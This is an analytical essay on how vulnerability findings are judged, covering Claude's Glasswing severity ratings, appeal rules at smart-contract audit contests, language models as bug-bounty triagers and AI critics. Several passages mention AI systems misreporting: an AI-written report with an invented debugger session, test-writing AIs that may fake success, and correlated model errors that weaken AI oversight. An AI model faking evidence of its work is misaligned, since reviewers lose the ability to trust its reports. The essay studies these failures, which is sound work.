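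Severity scores are unreliable in general, but ordinary inconsistency should raise about as many ratings as it lowers. Some of the tilt towards lower ratings comes from how Anthropic picked the findings. Reviewers looked mainly at those that Claude had rated highest, and any such group will include many that it overrated by mistake. Critical is also the highest rating, so reviewers could only keep it or lower it. These effects would produce some drop even if Claude were not biased towards high ratings, but probably not enough for reviewers to reject seven out of eight critical ratings.

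The same selection would also hide any serious flaws that Claude rated too low. Such a flaw would have had less than a 1% chance of reaching a reviewer by May, because Claude's rating worked as a first round of triage.

### VulnCheck's ledger comparison

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. In September 2026 Garrity found 202 entries marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. He questioned Anthropic's claimed true positive rate, then 91.4%, because more findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. He thought curl's experience in May was also a reason to doubt the rate.

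The comparison looked worse two months later, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and about 1,654 duplicate entries out of 7,349. The true positive rate had meanwhile risen to 94.2%, and VulnCheck asked how Anthropic was treating duplicates and withdrawals.

Under Anthropic's glossary, labelling an entry as withdrawn or duplicate doesn't necessarily mean that the bug wasn't real. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it has retracted the finding, but also if the bug was already known or if someone edited the details and so created a new entry. A duplicate entry describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings.

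Adding withdrawn and fixed findings together also doesn't give a meaningful total, because Anthropic can withdraw an entry immediately, while a fix depends on maintainers who may be months behind, and most entries are neither fixed nor withdrawn. It is fairer to compare withdrawals with all entries. Excluding duplicates, about 7% had been withdrawn by November. Even if every one of those was a false finding that a firm had wrongly approved, the true positive rate would fall from 94% to about 87%, still far above 11%.

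The duplicates affect the totals more seriously than the rate. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reports to maintainers after discovering that many repeated its other findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of these before anyone noticed. The number of candidates, which news reports quote most often, may include many more repeats that nobody has looked for.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202. The gap was wider in November, when the dashboard showed 629 and the ledger 217. The ledger may list a patched finding as "disclosed" until Anthropic publishes its details, but Garrity is right that outsiders can't reconcile the two counts.

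He also found that eighteen findings already had a patch when Anthropic reported them, which he rightly presents as a drawback of slow reporting. But if the developers fixed those bugs without having seen Claude's report, they confirmed Claude's findings more independently than a firm paid by Anthropic could. Li-Yates used later fixes in a similar way to check Google's rejections.

### Schneier and the missing data

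The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to Anthropic's evidence from the start. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay written with David Lie, he called the 89% agreement on severity "impressive, but incomplete" because it covered only reports that had survived the model's own filtering. He wanted the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, because other AI systems that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible-sounding flaws in code that has none.

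The firms' reviews have since shown that false alarms are uncommon in the findings Anthropic sends out for review, but not how many Claude produces before that stage, or how many are among the 31,590 candidates the firms had not reviewed by November.

In June, after the first Glasswing update, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data. Almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches, and Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

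Anthropic had given three reasons for the shortage of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic undercounts the patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The first reason was valid in May but no longer applied by November. Even if all 629 known patches had been for the 1,596 reports that maintainers had by May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Duplicates and unannounced fixes would reduce that share, but overload must explain much of it unless maintainers thought many of the findings weren't worth fixing. We can't tell from the totals which of these two explanations is right.

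Anthropic considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of its impact than the true positive rate. At curl, however, the number of patches did not indicate how many vulnerabilities the scanner had found. Within two weeks the team had dealt with about 30 of the 41 genuine problems from November, but only five of the 41 were vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. As a partial substitute, it publishes a hash of each finding, which is a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the code to check that the description hasn't been changed. A match proves that Anthropic had made the claim by the time it published the hash, but not that the claim was true.

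The danger to users doesn't justify withholding statistics that identify no particular flaw. Anthropic could have the firms review 400 candidates picked at random from every severity level, before any filtering. That is about 6% of the number of reviews they had completed by November, and it would be enough to estimate the share of real findings to within five percentage points. If the affected maintainers then said which of those they accepted as vulnerabilities, Anthropic could also fill in the missing figure for its serious findings.

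## Smart-contract audit contests: verdicts that can be appealed

Outsiders can't check most verdicts on Claude's findings, because Anthropic withholds the details of unpatched flaws. Audit contests for blockchain software are more open. Competitors can often read each other's reports, they make money when a rival's report is rejected, and some can ask the judge to reconsider.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls large sums of money. Before launching one, a project may publish the code and invite many people to search it for flaws at once, in return for shares of a prize pool. The organisers divide the pool according to how severe and how unusual each finding is (Consensys Diligence, *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics*, 2024). The Ethereum Foundation (2025) held such a contest for Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain. At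 Code4rena, which says it invented the format, people typically had one to three weeks to submit findings, and more than 100 took part in an average contest.

In 2024, Runtime Verification's *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* named Code4rena, Sherlock, Immunefi, CodeHawks and Cantina as the main platforms. Code4rena announced on 13 May 2026 that it would close after finishing its current contests, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown*. In August, Sherlock launched Audit Engine, which combines AI tools with human researchers and uses an AI system to judge the findings. Sherlock said at the time that it would also continue to run contests, but by October its documentation listed them as deprecated and replaced. Cantina and CodeHawks still publish rules for appeals, though that doesn't show how many contests they run. The Sherlock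 and Code4rena rules described below date from May 2026 unless another date is given, so they are close to the last versions either platform used.

### What a rival's rejection is worth

Sherlock gave points for each valid finding and divided the pool in proportion to them. If n people reported the same flaw, each received

weight × 0.9^(n − 1) ÷ n

points, where the weight was 5 for a high-severity flaw and 1 for a medium one. Low-severity flaws earned nothing. Code4rena's formula had the same form, with weights of 10 and 3 and a steeper discount for duplicates.

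Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara compete for $30,000. Ann and Ben each report a high-severity flaw, and Cara reports a medium one. The judge has accepted Ann's and Cara's reports and still has to rule on Ben's.

| Ruling on Ben's report | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, a separate flaw | $13,636 | $13,636 | $2,727 |
| Valid, the same flaw as Ann's | $12,273 | $12,273 | $5,455 |
| Invalid | $25,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

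Ann's prize nearly doubles if the judge rejects Ben's report. Cara also gains from a rejection, but she does slightly better if the judge merges Ben's report with Ann's, because Ann and Ben together then hold fewer points than Ann would alone. A merger lowers Ann's prize, so she has a reason to argue that the flaws are different.

In a bug bounty, the vendor saves money when it rejects a report. In this contest, the project pays $30,000 whatever the judge decides about Ben, so it has no financial reason to want his report rejected. One exception is a standard contract described by Zellic, Code4rena's owner, which returned 96% of the pool to the project if there were no high or medium findings. Under that contract, the project would get most of its money back if the judge rejected everything, but it would save nothing by having Ben's report rejected once the judge had accepted Ann's finding.

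### Sherlock: a weighted vote, then a judge

Sherlock's *Judging* divides the process into four phases. In the first, people voted on whether each report was high severity, medium severity or invalid, and whether it duplicated another. Each vote counted in proportion to the voter's signal, a score based mainly on how well that person judged other people's reports, unlike HackerOne's score of the same name. Signal could reach 1,000, and voting required at least 10. Voters shared a pot worth about 8% of the prize pool. In public contests, up to five of them committed to judging every report.

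A lead judge then decided the controversial cases, typically 1–10% of the total, and had to explain each decision in writing. After that, competitors had 24 hours to object, which Sherlock called escalating. The lead judge reviewed the disputed reports again and made the final decision on each. A second judge from Sherlock supervised, but would overturn a decision only if it was clearly wrong.

Sherlock deducted 2 signal for every objection, even a correct one. Commenting on somebody else's report at this stage required a signal of at least 100. A person could earn up to 100 by submitting valid findings, but had to judge well to go higher. Someone who had only found flaws could therefore object once, drop to 98, and be unable to challenge a rival's report until they had earned more.

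A more serious weakness of the first phase was that competitors could vote, and in private contests only they could. In the example, all the voters would share a judging pot of about $2,400, while Ann would gain $11,364 if Ben's report were wrongly rejected. Losing signal for a wrong vote is a small penalty by comparison. As a safeguard, Sherlock required more signal to settle a disputed report, which could also go to the lead judge. This works if enough disinterested people vote, which is least likely in a private contest.

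Voters also saw one another's votes and comments as they came in, so their agreement was weaker evidence than separate verdicts would have been.

### Code4rena: one judge and 48 hours

At Code4rena, a judge decided on the submissions. Judges could compete in a contest they judged only if they gave up any prize, according to Code4rena's guidance for judges. Competitors could usually read all the submissions during judging, but could not comment until the judge had reached preliminary verdicts.

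Competitors then had 48 hours to object. Code4rena's *Post-judging QA (PJQA)* gives the rules for contests that started on or after 9 January 2026. Competitors who had verified their identity and submitted at least one finding could object, but most could comment only on their own reports. Those with a senior status called SR could comment on anyone's. For earlier contests, only SR members could object. The project could comment too.

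Objecting was free, although a person's track record limited how many comments they could make. Objectors could adjust a proof of concept or elaborate on a point already made, but they could not introduce new evidence, and the argument had to be in the original report. This rule stops people from sending a vague claim and working out the details later. It also means that a real flaw can stay rejected because its finder explained it badly, as Shreateh first did at Facebook.

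The same judge considered the objections and made the final decision. Objectors lost no money if they failed, but they could lose the right to comment if they kept arguing after the judge replied. Contests on code already in use normally had no objection phase, because letting competitors read the reports would have exposed live flaws.

In a published set of rulings, Code4rena's judges proposed a stricter system of paid appeals to a panel whose members would earn $100 per ruling (Code4rena, 2023). They noted that the original judge would be held accountable for very clear mistakes but would also "stand to gain from abuse of appeals". They were also wary of penalising people whose appeals had divided the panel. The 2026 contest rules have no such fee or panel.

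Cantina's *Escalation Procedures* describes a third approach, in which a failed objector does pay.

| | Sherlock | Code4rena | Cantina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | The author, or anyone with 100 signal | The author, SR members and the project | The author |
| Cost of objecting | 2 signal, win or lose | None | $100 if the objection fails |
| Who decides | The lead judge, under supervision | The original judge | Cantina |

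Sherlock, Code4rena and CodeHawks all handle appeals internally, whereas a reporter who objected to curl's refusal took the case to MITRE, an outside body. At Sherlock and Code4rena, an appeal was mostly a request for the same person to reconsider. Cyfrin's *How to Appeal*, which covers CodeHawks, lets people defend their own entries and challenge other competitors', and warns that judges may disregard low-effort appeals.

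### What the judges were deciding

Sherlock tried to leave less room for disagreement about severity than CVSS does. It rated a flaw high if it let someone cause a direct loss of more than 1% and more than $10 without extensive outside conditions. It rated a flaw medium if the loss exceeded 0.01% and $10 but needed particular conditions. Sherlock told judges to ignore how likely an attack was, so they couldn't dismiss a flaw by arguing that nobody would do this, as curl's maintainers sometimes do.

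These thresholds work because smart contracts handle money, so losses are easy to count. The rules still needed many exceptions, including for careless administrators and odd tokens, and the lead judge could override the rules with a written reason. Past decisions did not bind later judges, because Sherlock didn't want to repeat earlier mistakes.

Code4rena's verdicts are harder to interpret as judgments about the code. Its judges could reject a true report if it added no value for the project. Under its rules, standards would also shift with the quality of the other submissions, so a report accepted in one contest might be rejected in another with stronger submissions. Training or testing an AI judge on these verdicts would partly reward it for ranking reports against their competition.

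Many objections also concerned questions other than whether a flaw existed. Code4rena meant its objection phase to catch inconsistent use of its criteria and wrongly grouped duplicates. Two reports were duplicates if one reasonable fix would stop both attacks, and that can be hard to judge even when everyone agrees that both attacks work.

### How often did objections succeed?

Neither platform's rules give the share of objections that changed a verdict, but Sherlock did calculate something close to it, the "accepted escalation ratio". Under a 2024 version of Sherlock's *The Lead Judge's Role*, the judge's fixed pay started at 110% of a base amount and fell by ten times this ratio. A ratio of 2% would have reduced the pay to 90% of the base, and a ratio of 11% would have reduced it to zero, so Sherlock evidently expected few objections to succeed.

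Under the later rules, objections typically changed no more than roughly a tenth of all verdicts, if the 1–10% of reports that went to the lead judge included the escalated ones, as the wording suggests. Sherlock also said voters often judged 90% of reports accurately within 12 to 24 hours. "Accurately" presumably means in line with the final verdict, so this figure measures how stable the verdicts were and can't reveal a mistake that everyone shared.

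Code4rena usually published all the submissions and any objections not marked private with its final report. Researchers could use those records to count successful objections by type. To estimate how often judges missed a vulnerability, they would need to separate rejected flaws that turned out to be real from regrouped duplicates.

### Who objects to a wrong verdict?

If the judge wrongly accepts Ben's report, Ann and Cara both lose money, and either may object. If the judge wrongly rejects it, only Ben loses, and the other two gain by keeping quiet. Ten people who reported the same flaw would all have a reason to contest its rejection, but when only Ben found the flaw, which is when the project most needs to hear about it, nobody else will defend the report unless the project itself speaks up.

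Cantina lets only a finding's author object to its verdict, and Code4rena applies the same rule to ordinary competitors. Nobody with a competing finding can then challenge a false acceptance. The rule prevents many self-serving complaints, but the platforms lose the unpaid checking that makes contests interesting.

That checking is also less thorough than the three-person example implies. Suppose a $100,000 pool is divided into 100 points, and one of them belongs to a false medium-severity report. A competitor with 5 points would gain about $50 by getting the report removed, which hardly pays for reading it and writing an objection. A competitor with 30 points would gain about $300. If the false report were high-severity and held 5 of the 100 points, these gains would rise to about $260 and $1,580. Leading competitors therefore have most of the incentive to check reports, and they will focus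 on the largest claims.

The short objection window favours the same people. Sherlock allowed 24 hours, but reading 500 reports at five minutes each takes almost 42. Someone who had spent the previous week voting on the reports would already know which to dispute, while someone with a full-time job elsewhere could probably defend only their own.

### Deposits, daily caps and withheld payouts

Platforms have also made it costlier to send a bad report. Sherlock said it received hundreds of invalid reports in every contest. It once fined people for them in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, but from July 2023 it instead withheld each person's prizes until they had submitted two valid findings and at least 20% of their reports since the change were valid. It then paid the prizes in full.

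Sherlock required at least two valid reports before paying a new account. If someone whose reports are right 5% of the time sends ten from a new account, there is a 40% chance that at least one is valid, but only a 9% chance that at least two are. Opening another account gets round a low reputation score but not this rule, because each new account starts with its prizes withheld. A newcomer who is right half the time and sends four reports has about a 69% chance of being paid straight away, and otherwise has to wait.

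Immunefi limits newcomers to one report every 24 hours until they have been paid for a report, according to Oyama and colleagues. It also bans people who open extra accounts to avoid its limits. The cap costs newcomers no money, but one who finds three flaws in a day must wait two days to report the last.

Cantina lets each bounty programme set the size of its refundable deposit, and gives $10 and $100 as examples. The reporter loses the deposit only if the report is low-effort or AI-generated. AI generation is now a poor test of quality, because nearly all of curl's good reports in 2026 showed signs of AI use. Code4rena's bounties took a 25 USDC deposit and kept it whenever a report was invalid. That rule is simpler to apply, but it also charges people for honest mistakes.

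| Rule | What a careless newcomer loses | What a careful newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock's withheld payouts | Prizes for occasional lucky findings | Time, until a second finding is valid |
| Immunefi's daily cap | The ability to send many reports at once | Time, if they find several flaws together |
| Cantina's deposit | The deposit, if Cantina calls the report low-effort | Use of the money during review |
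| Code4rena's bounty deposit | 25 USDC per invalid report | 25 USDC per honest mistake |

Small deposits do little to deter wrong reports when rewards are large. If a report costs $1 to produce and the bounty is $10,000, Code4rena's deposit raises the break-even chance of success from 0.01% to only about 0.26%, so a submitter could still profit with hundreds of wrong reports for each right one. Withholding prizes works better for contests, because the amount at risk grows with what the person stands to win.

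### Do stakes draw out informed objections?

A stake should discourage people who doubt their own case, but a flat one does so unevenly. Under Cantina's rule, an author with a chance p of winning gains by objecting when

p × prize > (1 − p) × $100.

If Ben's rejected finding is worth $13,636, he should object even at a 1% chance of success. If it is worth $50 because many others reported it too, he needs to be at least two-thirds sure. The penalty therefore does little to filter out weak objections over large prizes, where judges most need the help, and it deters many correct objections over small ones. Cantina also takes the $100 from future contest winnings, so someone who never wins again pays nothing.

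Sherlock required a stake in USDC before it switched to signal, according to its *How it Works for Protocols*. Nobody can buy signal, so the change removed the advantage of having money. It favoured people who had judged many contests, which is at least some evidence that they can recognise a flaw. That barrier seems right for challenging a rival's report. It is harder to justify for authors defending their own findings, because an expert may enter only one contest and still be right.

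The largest charge for an appeal is outside contests, in Sherlock's bug bounties, where a reporter who disagrees with the first decision can pay $1,000 to take it to a higher level. A researcher without $1,000 to spare can't appeal, however good the report. Sherlock's *Dispute Resolution* justifies the higher level by saying that staff at a bounty platform "may be biased", because the platform earns money only if a report is paid. That bias would favour accepting reports, so the reporters who most need the appeal are those whose findings were rejected despite it.

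## Language models as triagers

In an audit contest, rivals have a reason to point out a judge's mistakes. A vendor that relies on a language model to triage bounty reports has no such help, so it needs to know in advance how often the model will be wrong. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving models old reports and comparing the models' verdicts with human verdicts.

### Judging 9,942 published reports

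In November 2025 Zheng and colleagues tested models on 9,942 public HackerOne reports from 316 programmes. Vendors had accepted 8,542 of them and rejected 1,400. The researchers prompted GPT-5 and DeepSeek to act as an expert reviewer and answer 1 for a valid report or 0 for an invalid one, defined as informative, not applicable or spam. The models received only the report's text. The researchers also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on four fifths of the reports, and compared all three models on the remaining 1,989.

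The last column below applies each model's error rates to a queue in which 25% of reports are valid, the share HackerOne gave for March 2026.

| Judge | Verdicts matching the human one | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected | Valid share of accepted reports, in a 25% valid queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% | 33% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the reports | 88% | 96% | 43% | 36% |
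| Accepting everything | 86% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

GPT-5 would hardly be worth using as a filter. It would raise the share of valid reports from 25% to 30%, but would discard 9% of the real flaws. In the test itself, people had accepted about two thirds of the reports it rejected.

The reasons for rejection help explain why the models did badly. The study sorts them into 15 categories, based on reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the collection. Twelve of the categories fall under "informative". They include files that look sensitive but are meant to be public, test passwords that don't give access to anything, and behaviour the vendor chose on purpose. A report of any of these can be completely accurate without containing anything that shows the vendor doesn't mind.

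Giving GPT-5 the vendor's list of systems in scope lowered its agreement with people on information disclosure reports from 78% to 70%. Giving it precedents helped a lot. For each report, the researchers retrieved up to three similar ones with known outcomes and included the reason for any rejection. GPT-5 then rejected 86% of the invalid reports, up from 29%, and still accepted 89% of the valid ones. If 25% of the reports in a queue were valid, two thirds of those it accepted would be valid.

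That is a large improvement, but it comes from one type of flaw, and precedents help most with claims that vendors have seen before. In the study's example, the new report cited the retrieved report. A triager can reasonably look up an earlier ruling, but we can infer little from this result about how the model would judge a kind of flaw nobody had reported.

### Past verdicts as an answer key

Like Elastic's comparison with its engineers, the test treats the human verdict as correct, so a model scores a point for repeating a reviewer's mistake. How much this matters depends on how often the model repeats those mistakes. Suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time and a model agrees with them on 85% of reports. The model is right 90% of the time if it repeats none of their errors, but only 80% of the time if it repeats all of them.

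The study is also limited to public reports, and a report becomes public only if somebody decides to publish it. Vendors have little reason to publish spam, so 86% of the collection is valid, far more than in a working queue. The rejected reports that were published may be unusually interesting or disputed, and so harder to judge than the average bad report. But the models may have been trained on some of these reports and their verdicts, which would make those reports easier to judge. The study can't show which effect is larger, and it has no reports from private programmes.

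### Did reputation sway the reviewers?

Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs that the reporter's name affects the verdict. They found 259 pairs of reports with very similar text but different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%), and the other reporter did in 66. The remaining 38 pairs were ties.

This is weak evidence of favouritism. The reputation scores came from reporters' profiles after the verdicts, and accepted reports raise a reporter's score, so the verdicts may have affected the scores. Similar reports can also describe flaws that matter on one site but not on another. In the study's main example, two people each reported a site that lacked protection against clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks visitors into clicking on a page they can't see. Palo Alto Software fixed the flaw in a web application, while Kubernetes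 closed the report about its public website because a click there couldn't change anything sensitive. The first reporter had 8,342 reputation points and the second had 44, but the difference between the sites explains the verdicts at least as well as reputation does.

A second test used reports that RoBERTa rejected. People had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation ones, a gap the study attributes to leniency towards trusted reporters. But its published error rates imply that vendors had accepted about 93% of all reports from the first group and 79% from the second. If the model's error rates are the same for both groups, a larger share of its rejections will be mistakes in the group with more valid reports. At the error rates for the low-reputation group, but with 93% of reports valid, people would have accepted 60% of RoBERTa's rejections,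 which accounts for the whole gap.

Reviewers may well favour people they know. To find out, a platform could show the same report to different reviewers under different names.

### Stronger tests in 2026

Elastic's AI triager is a better guide to what a model can do in practice because it was built for a real queue and uses information about the company's products and policies. It agreed with past human verdicts on 85% of 764 reports. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of corrections raised its agreement with people from 75% to 84% and its precision from 52% to 68%, which means engineers had still rejected about a third of the reports it would have accepted.

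The biggest gain came from telling the system how often engineers had accepted each category of flaw. These rates run from single digits to more than 50%, and the system requires more evidence where the rate is low. This should reduce false acceptances, but if engineers had been wrongly dismissing some category for years, the system would learn to require especially strong evidence for it.

Elastic tuned its rules on its whole history of more than 3,300 reports, so the 764 were probably not new to the system. Testing on that history also exposed problems that had not appeared in the small sample, including too much scepticism about cross-site scripting. The company says that performance on new reports is "the number that matters" and promises to publish it.

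Models also have trouble judging severity when they read full reports. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. With prompting alone, no model got the severity level right for more than 49.6% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Under every prompt, models overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

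Feng and colleagues give a good explanation for the upward tilt in scores. One plausible route to serious harm justifies a high score, but a low score requires that no such route exists, which reports rarely establish. The same reasoning could explain why GPT-5 accepted so many invalid reports.

The eight models are old, but a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, made a similar mistake. One report said that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the demonstrated effect from the reporter's claims, the score fell to 4.2. Huntr published a score of 8.1 for this flaw and NVD published 3.5, so whether the model had overrated it depends on which published score one treats as correct.

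### What the platforms measure

HackerOne has gone further than Elastic by letting its Hai triage agent close some reports on its own. In November 2026 Lee wrote that agents were processing close to 50% of total volume.

HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment* describes a separate tool for customers that recommends a verdict, which a person must approve. The tool bases its recommendation partly on how the programme treated similar reports before. This is close to the method that helped GPT-5, but it also means that one wrong closure could lead the tool to recommend another.

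Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on the simpler verdicts, and that HackerOne expanded automatic closing only after the agents had beaten its baseline. He doesn't give the baseline or the agents' score, or say how HackerOne decides which verdicts were correct. The numbers he publishes are about speed. For example, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October. The company also asks reporters and customers to rate its triage from one to five, but a reporter may give a correct rejection a low rating.

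A false rejection rate would be more useful, because even a low rate would matter at this scale. If agents closed half of the 46,947 reports that arrived in March and were wrong once in 200 closures, they would dismiss about 117 real flaws. Some of those flaws would be reviewed again, because a reporter who comments on an automatically closed report has it sent to a person, and the programme can reopen it. HackerOne could publish how often these reviews overturn the agent, although that would leave out reporters who did not contest the closure.

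The bounty platform HackenProof offers three levels of automation in its *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services*: manual triage, a version in which an AI called hBrain makes the first pass, and a recommended hybrid in which analysts confirm every decision. The company promises a first validation within two hours and advertises more than 85,000 validated reports. It gives no error rate for any of the three options, so a customer can't tell how many real flaws the AI version might miss while saving on human labour.

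The developer of Splunk's AI triage tool tracks how often its verdicts later change and how often cases reopen, which comes closer to measuring accuracy. These measures can reveal a wrong rejection only if someone returns to the report.

### Running a test instead of reading an argument

A model that can run the software can try a reported attack, rather than only judge whether the report's argument is convincing. XBOW, an AI tool that reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, relies on trying the attack. Its leader, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, credits fixed, non-AI checks for its success and says there are "good reasons not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

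*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents looked for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and other agents tried to refute what they found. More than 80 agents worked on the project. Ten dedicated reviewers unanimously endorsed one supposed flaw, which would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to malformed ones. Another agent, starting afresh, then compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases and found that the flaw did not exist.

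After that, Agarwal required a practical test. Across seven targets, his system discarded about 79% of some 171 candidates, mostly through argument, so argument can still remove weak claims with little effort, but it isn't enough to confirm a claim.

An AI that writes the test may fake success, as did the reporter who sent curl an invented debugger session. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by dividing the work among three agents. The first checks the report's facts against the code and documentation, the second writes and runs a test, and the third independently reruns the test and examines the evidence. The system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It could not have rejected more than all the false reports, so the ordinary agents rejected at most about a tenth of them.

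The first agent sometimes judges a report without running a test. One report claimed that a program broke the rules of the Rust programming language by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The agent compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and correctly rejected the report.

A failed test proves less than a successful one, and HackerOne's testing agent allows for this. It tests only for certain kinds of flaw, on systems it can reach through a browser without logging in, and returns "inconclusive" for anything else (HackerOne). Testing for a flaw that lets one customer read another's files usually requires two accounts, so the agent usually can't test for it.

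### MDASH: debate, then proof

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH, an AI system that searches the company's own code for flaws and checks them through argument and testing. Some agents read the code and propose flaws. Others debate whether an attacker could reach and exploit each one. The system then merges duplicates and, where the type of flaw allows, builds and runs an input that should trigger the flaw.

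| Test | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice driver with planted flaws | 21 of 21 found, no false alarms | Detection and false alarms, in one run on one small program |
| Past cases in the Windows log-file driver | 96% of 28 found | Detection of flaws that Microsoft had confirmed |
| Past cases in the Windows network driver | 7 of 7 found | The same, from very few cases |
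| CyberGym, a public benchmark | 88% of 1,507 reproduced | Reproduction of true claims from a description |

The first result is the cleanest, because Microsoft had never published the driver and the models could not have learned the answers in training. But Microsoft uses the driver to interview security researchers, so it contains far more flaws than ordinary code of its size and is an easier test than heavily reviewed code like curl's.

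The tests on past cases give no count of false alarms. They may also overstate MDASH's ability, since Microsoft built its agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes, possibly including some of the same ones. For the log-file driver, Microsoft also wrote an extension that can construct a triggering file. Microsoft cautions that the results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find. A score of seven out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate of about 60%. The 16 new vulnerabilities that MDASH helped engineers find, listed in Microsoft's May 2026 security update, are better evidence of its practical value.

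None of this measures how well MDASH would judge outsiders' reports. MDASH proposes its own candidates, so it starts with the exact location of each and a full copy of the code. CyberGym comes closest to triage because it supplies a description of somebody else's finding, but every description is true, so it doesn't test whether a system would believe a false one. A triager that reproduced real flaws at MDASH's rate and rejected every report it couldn't reproduce would dismiss about one real flaw in nine.

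Outsiders' reports are also often vague. Of the CyberGym failures in which MDASH searched the wrong part of the code, 82% came from vague descriptions that named no function or file. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on a system for writing exploits, estimates from a sample that roughly half of real-world security advisories lacked proof that the flaw was exploitable. Those were public advisories, so raw reports may be better or worse. A vendor can demand proof, as Google did in March, but many reporters' tests depend on an old version or an unusual configuration. Elastic finds that this is a common reason it can't reproduce a reported flaw.

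### When the reporter and the triager share a mistake

Submitters can word a report to sway an automated judge. An honest report can also mislead the judge if the AI that wrote it and the AI that reads it are prone to the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable, so better models won't necessarily make fewer of the same mistakes as each other.

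False reports written by an AI have already fooled one model. If the reporter's and triager's models are each wrong about a share q of claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the triager is wrong about a claim the reporter got wrong is

q + ρ(1 − q).

If the reporting model and the triaging model are each wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors are independent, the triager would miss about 10% of the reporter's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different AI judges, which would raise that share to 32%. For two judges trained from the same base model, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, which would raise it to about 44%. These correlations come from other judging tasks, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a triager with a good overall record could still do badly on AI-written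 reports.

Vendors may use the same model at several stages without meaning to. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, name Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as the company's only AI processing partners, and Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* describes Hai as integrated with Claude. Elastic accepts only the reports that HackerOne's AI has passed, then uses Claude to analyse them and a second time to review the analysis. If the reporter also used Claude, Claude models could have judged the claim four times before an engineer at Elastic saw it. The four agents have different instructions and information, so they won't always agree, but four favourable verdicts are much weaker evidence than they seem.

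Using a reviewer model from another developer helps somewhat. In Agarwal's project, such reviewers removed about five false findings that had survived every earlier stage. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that mixing model families did not reliably make errors more independent. Testing the reported flaw on the program is a better safeguard, because the result doesn't depend on whether the models agree.

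Testing can't help with a flaw that no model looks for. Sprague argues that people who hunt with the same leading models share blind spots, so human researchers are still needed. Her company sells access to those researchers, but the argument is sound. Models can also all reject a real flaw. Agarwal's reviewers unanimously dismissed a finding in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. The finding was later revived and became CVE-2026-41254.

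## AI critics and the judging of their critiques

The models in these tests judged reports about software. Researchers have also trained AI critics to find mistakes in summaries and proofs, where a judge usually can't check whether a reported mistake is real by running code.

### Critics for summaries and code, 2022 to 2024

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. They asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary of some aspect of a long text, and gave some of them eight model-written critiques to adopt or edit. The people given critiques found about 50% more faults than those working alone, and took only slightly longer.

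A longer list of faults helps only if the extra faults are real. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries containing a deliberate flaw and then judge the critiques others made of those summaries.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
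| Invalid critiques per summary, calculated from the two rows above | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but people with help also produced about 70% more invalid ones, because they produced more of everything.

The models also seemed to detect flaws that they didn't point out. Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to tell good summaries from bad ones with its ability to name what was wrong, and saw no evidence that the gap between the two shrank in larger models. Bug bounties offer little guidance here, because triagers close reports that contain only a suspicion.

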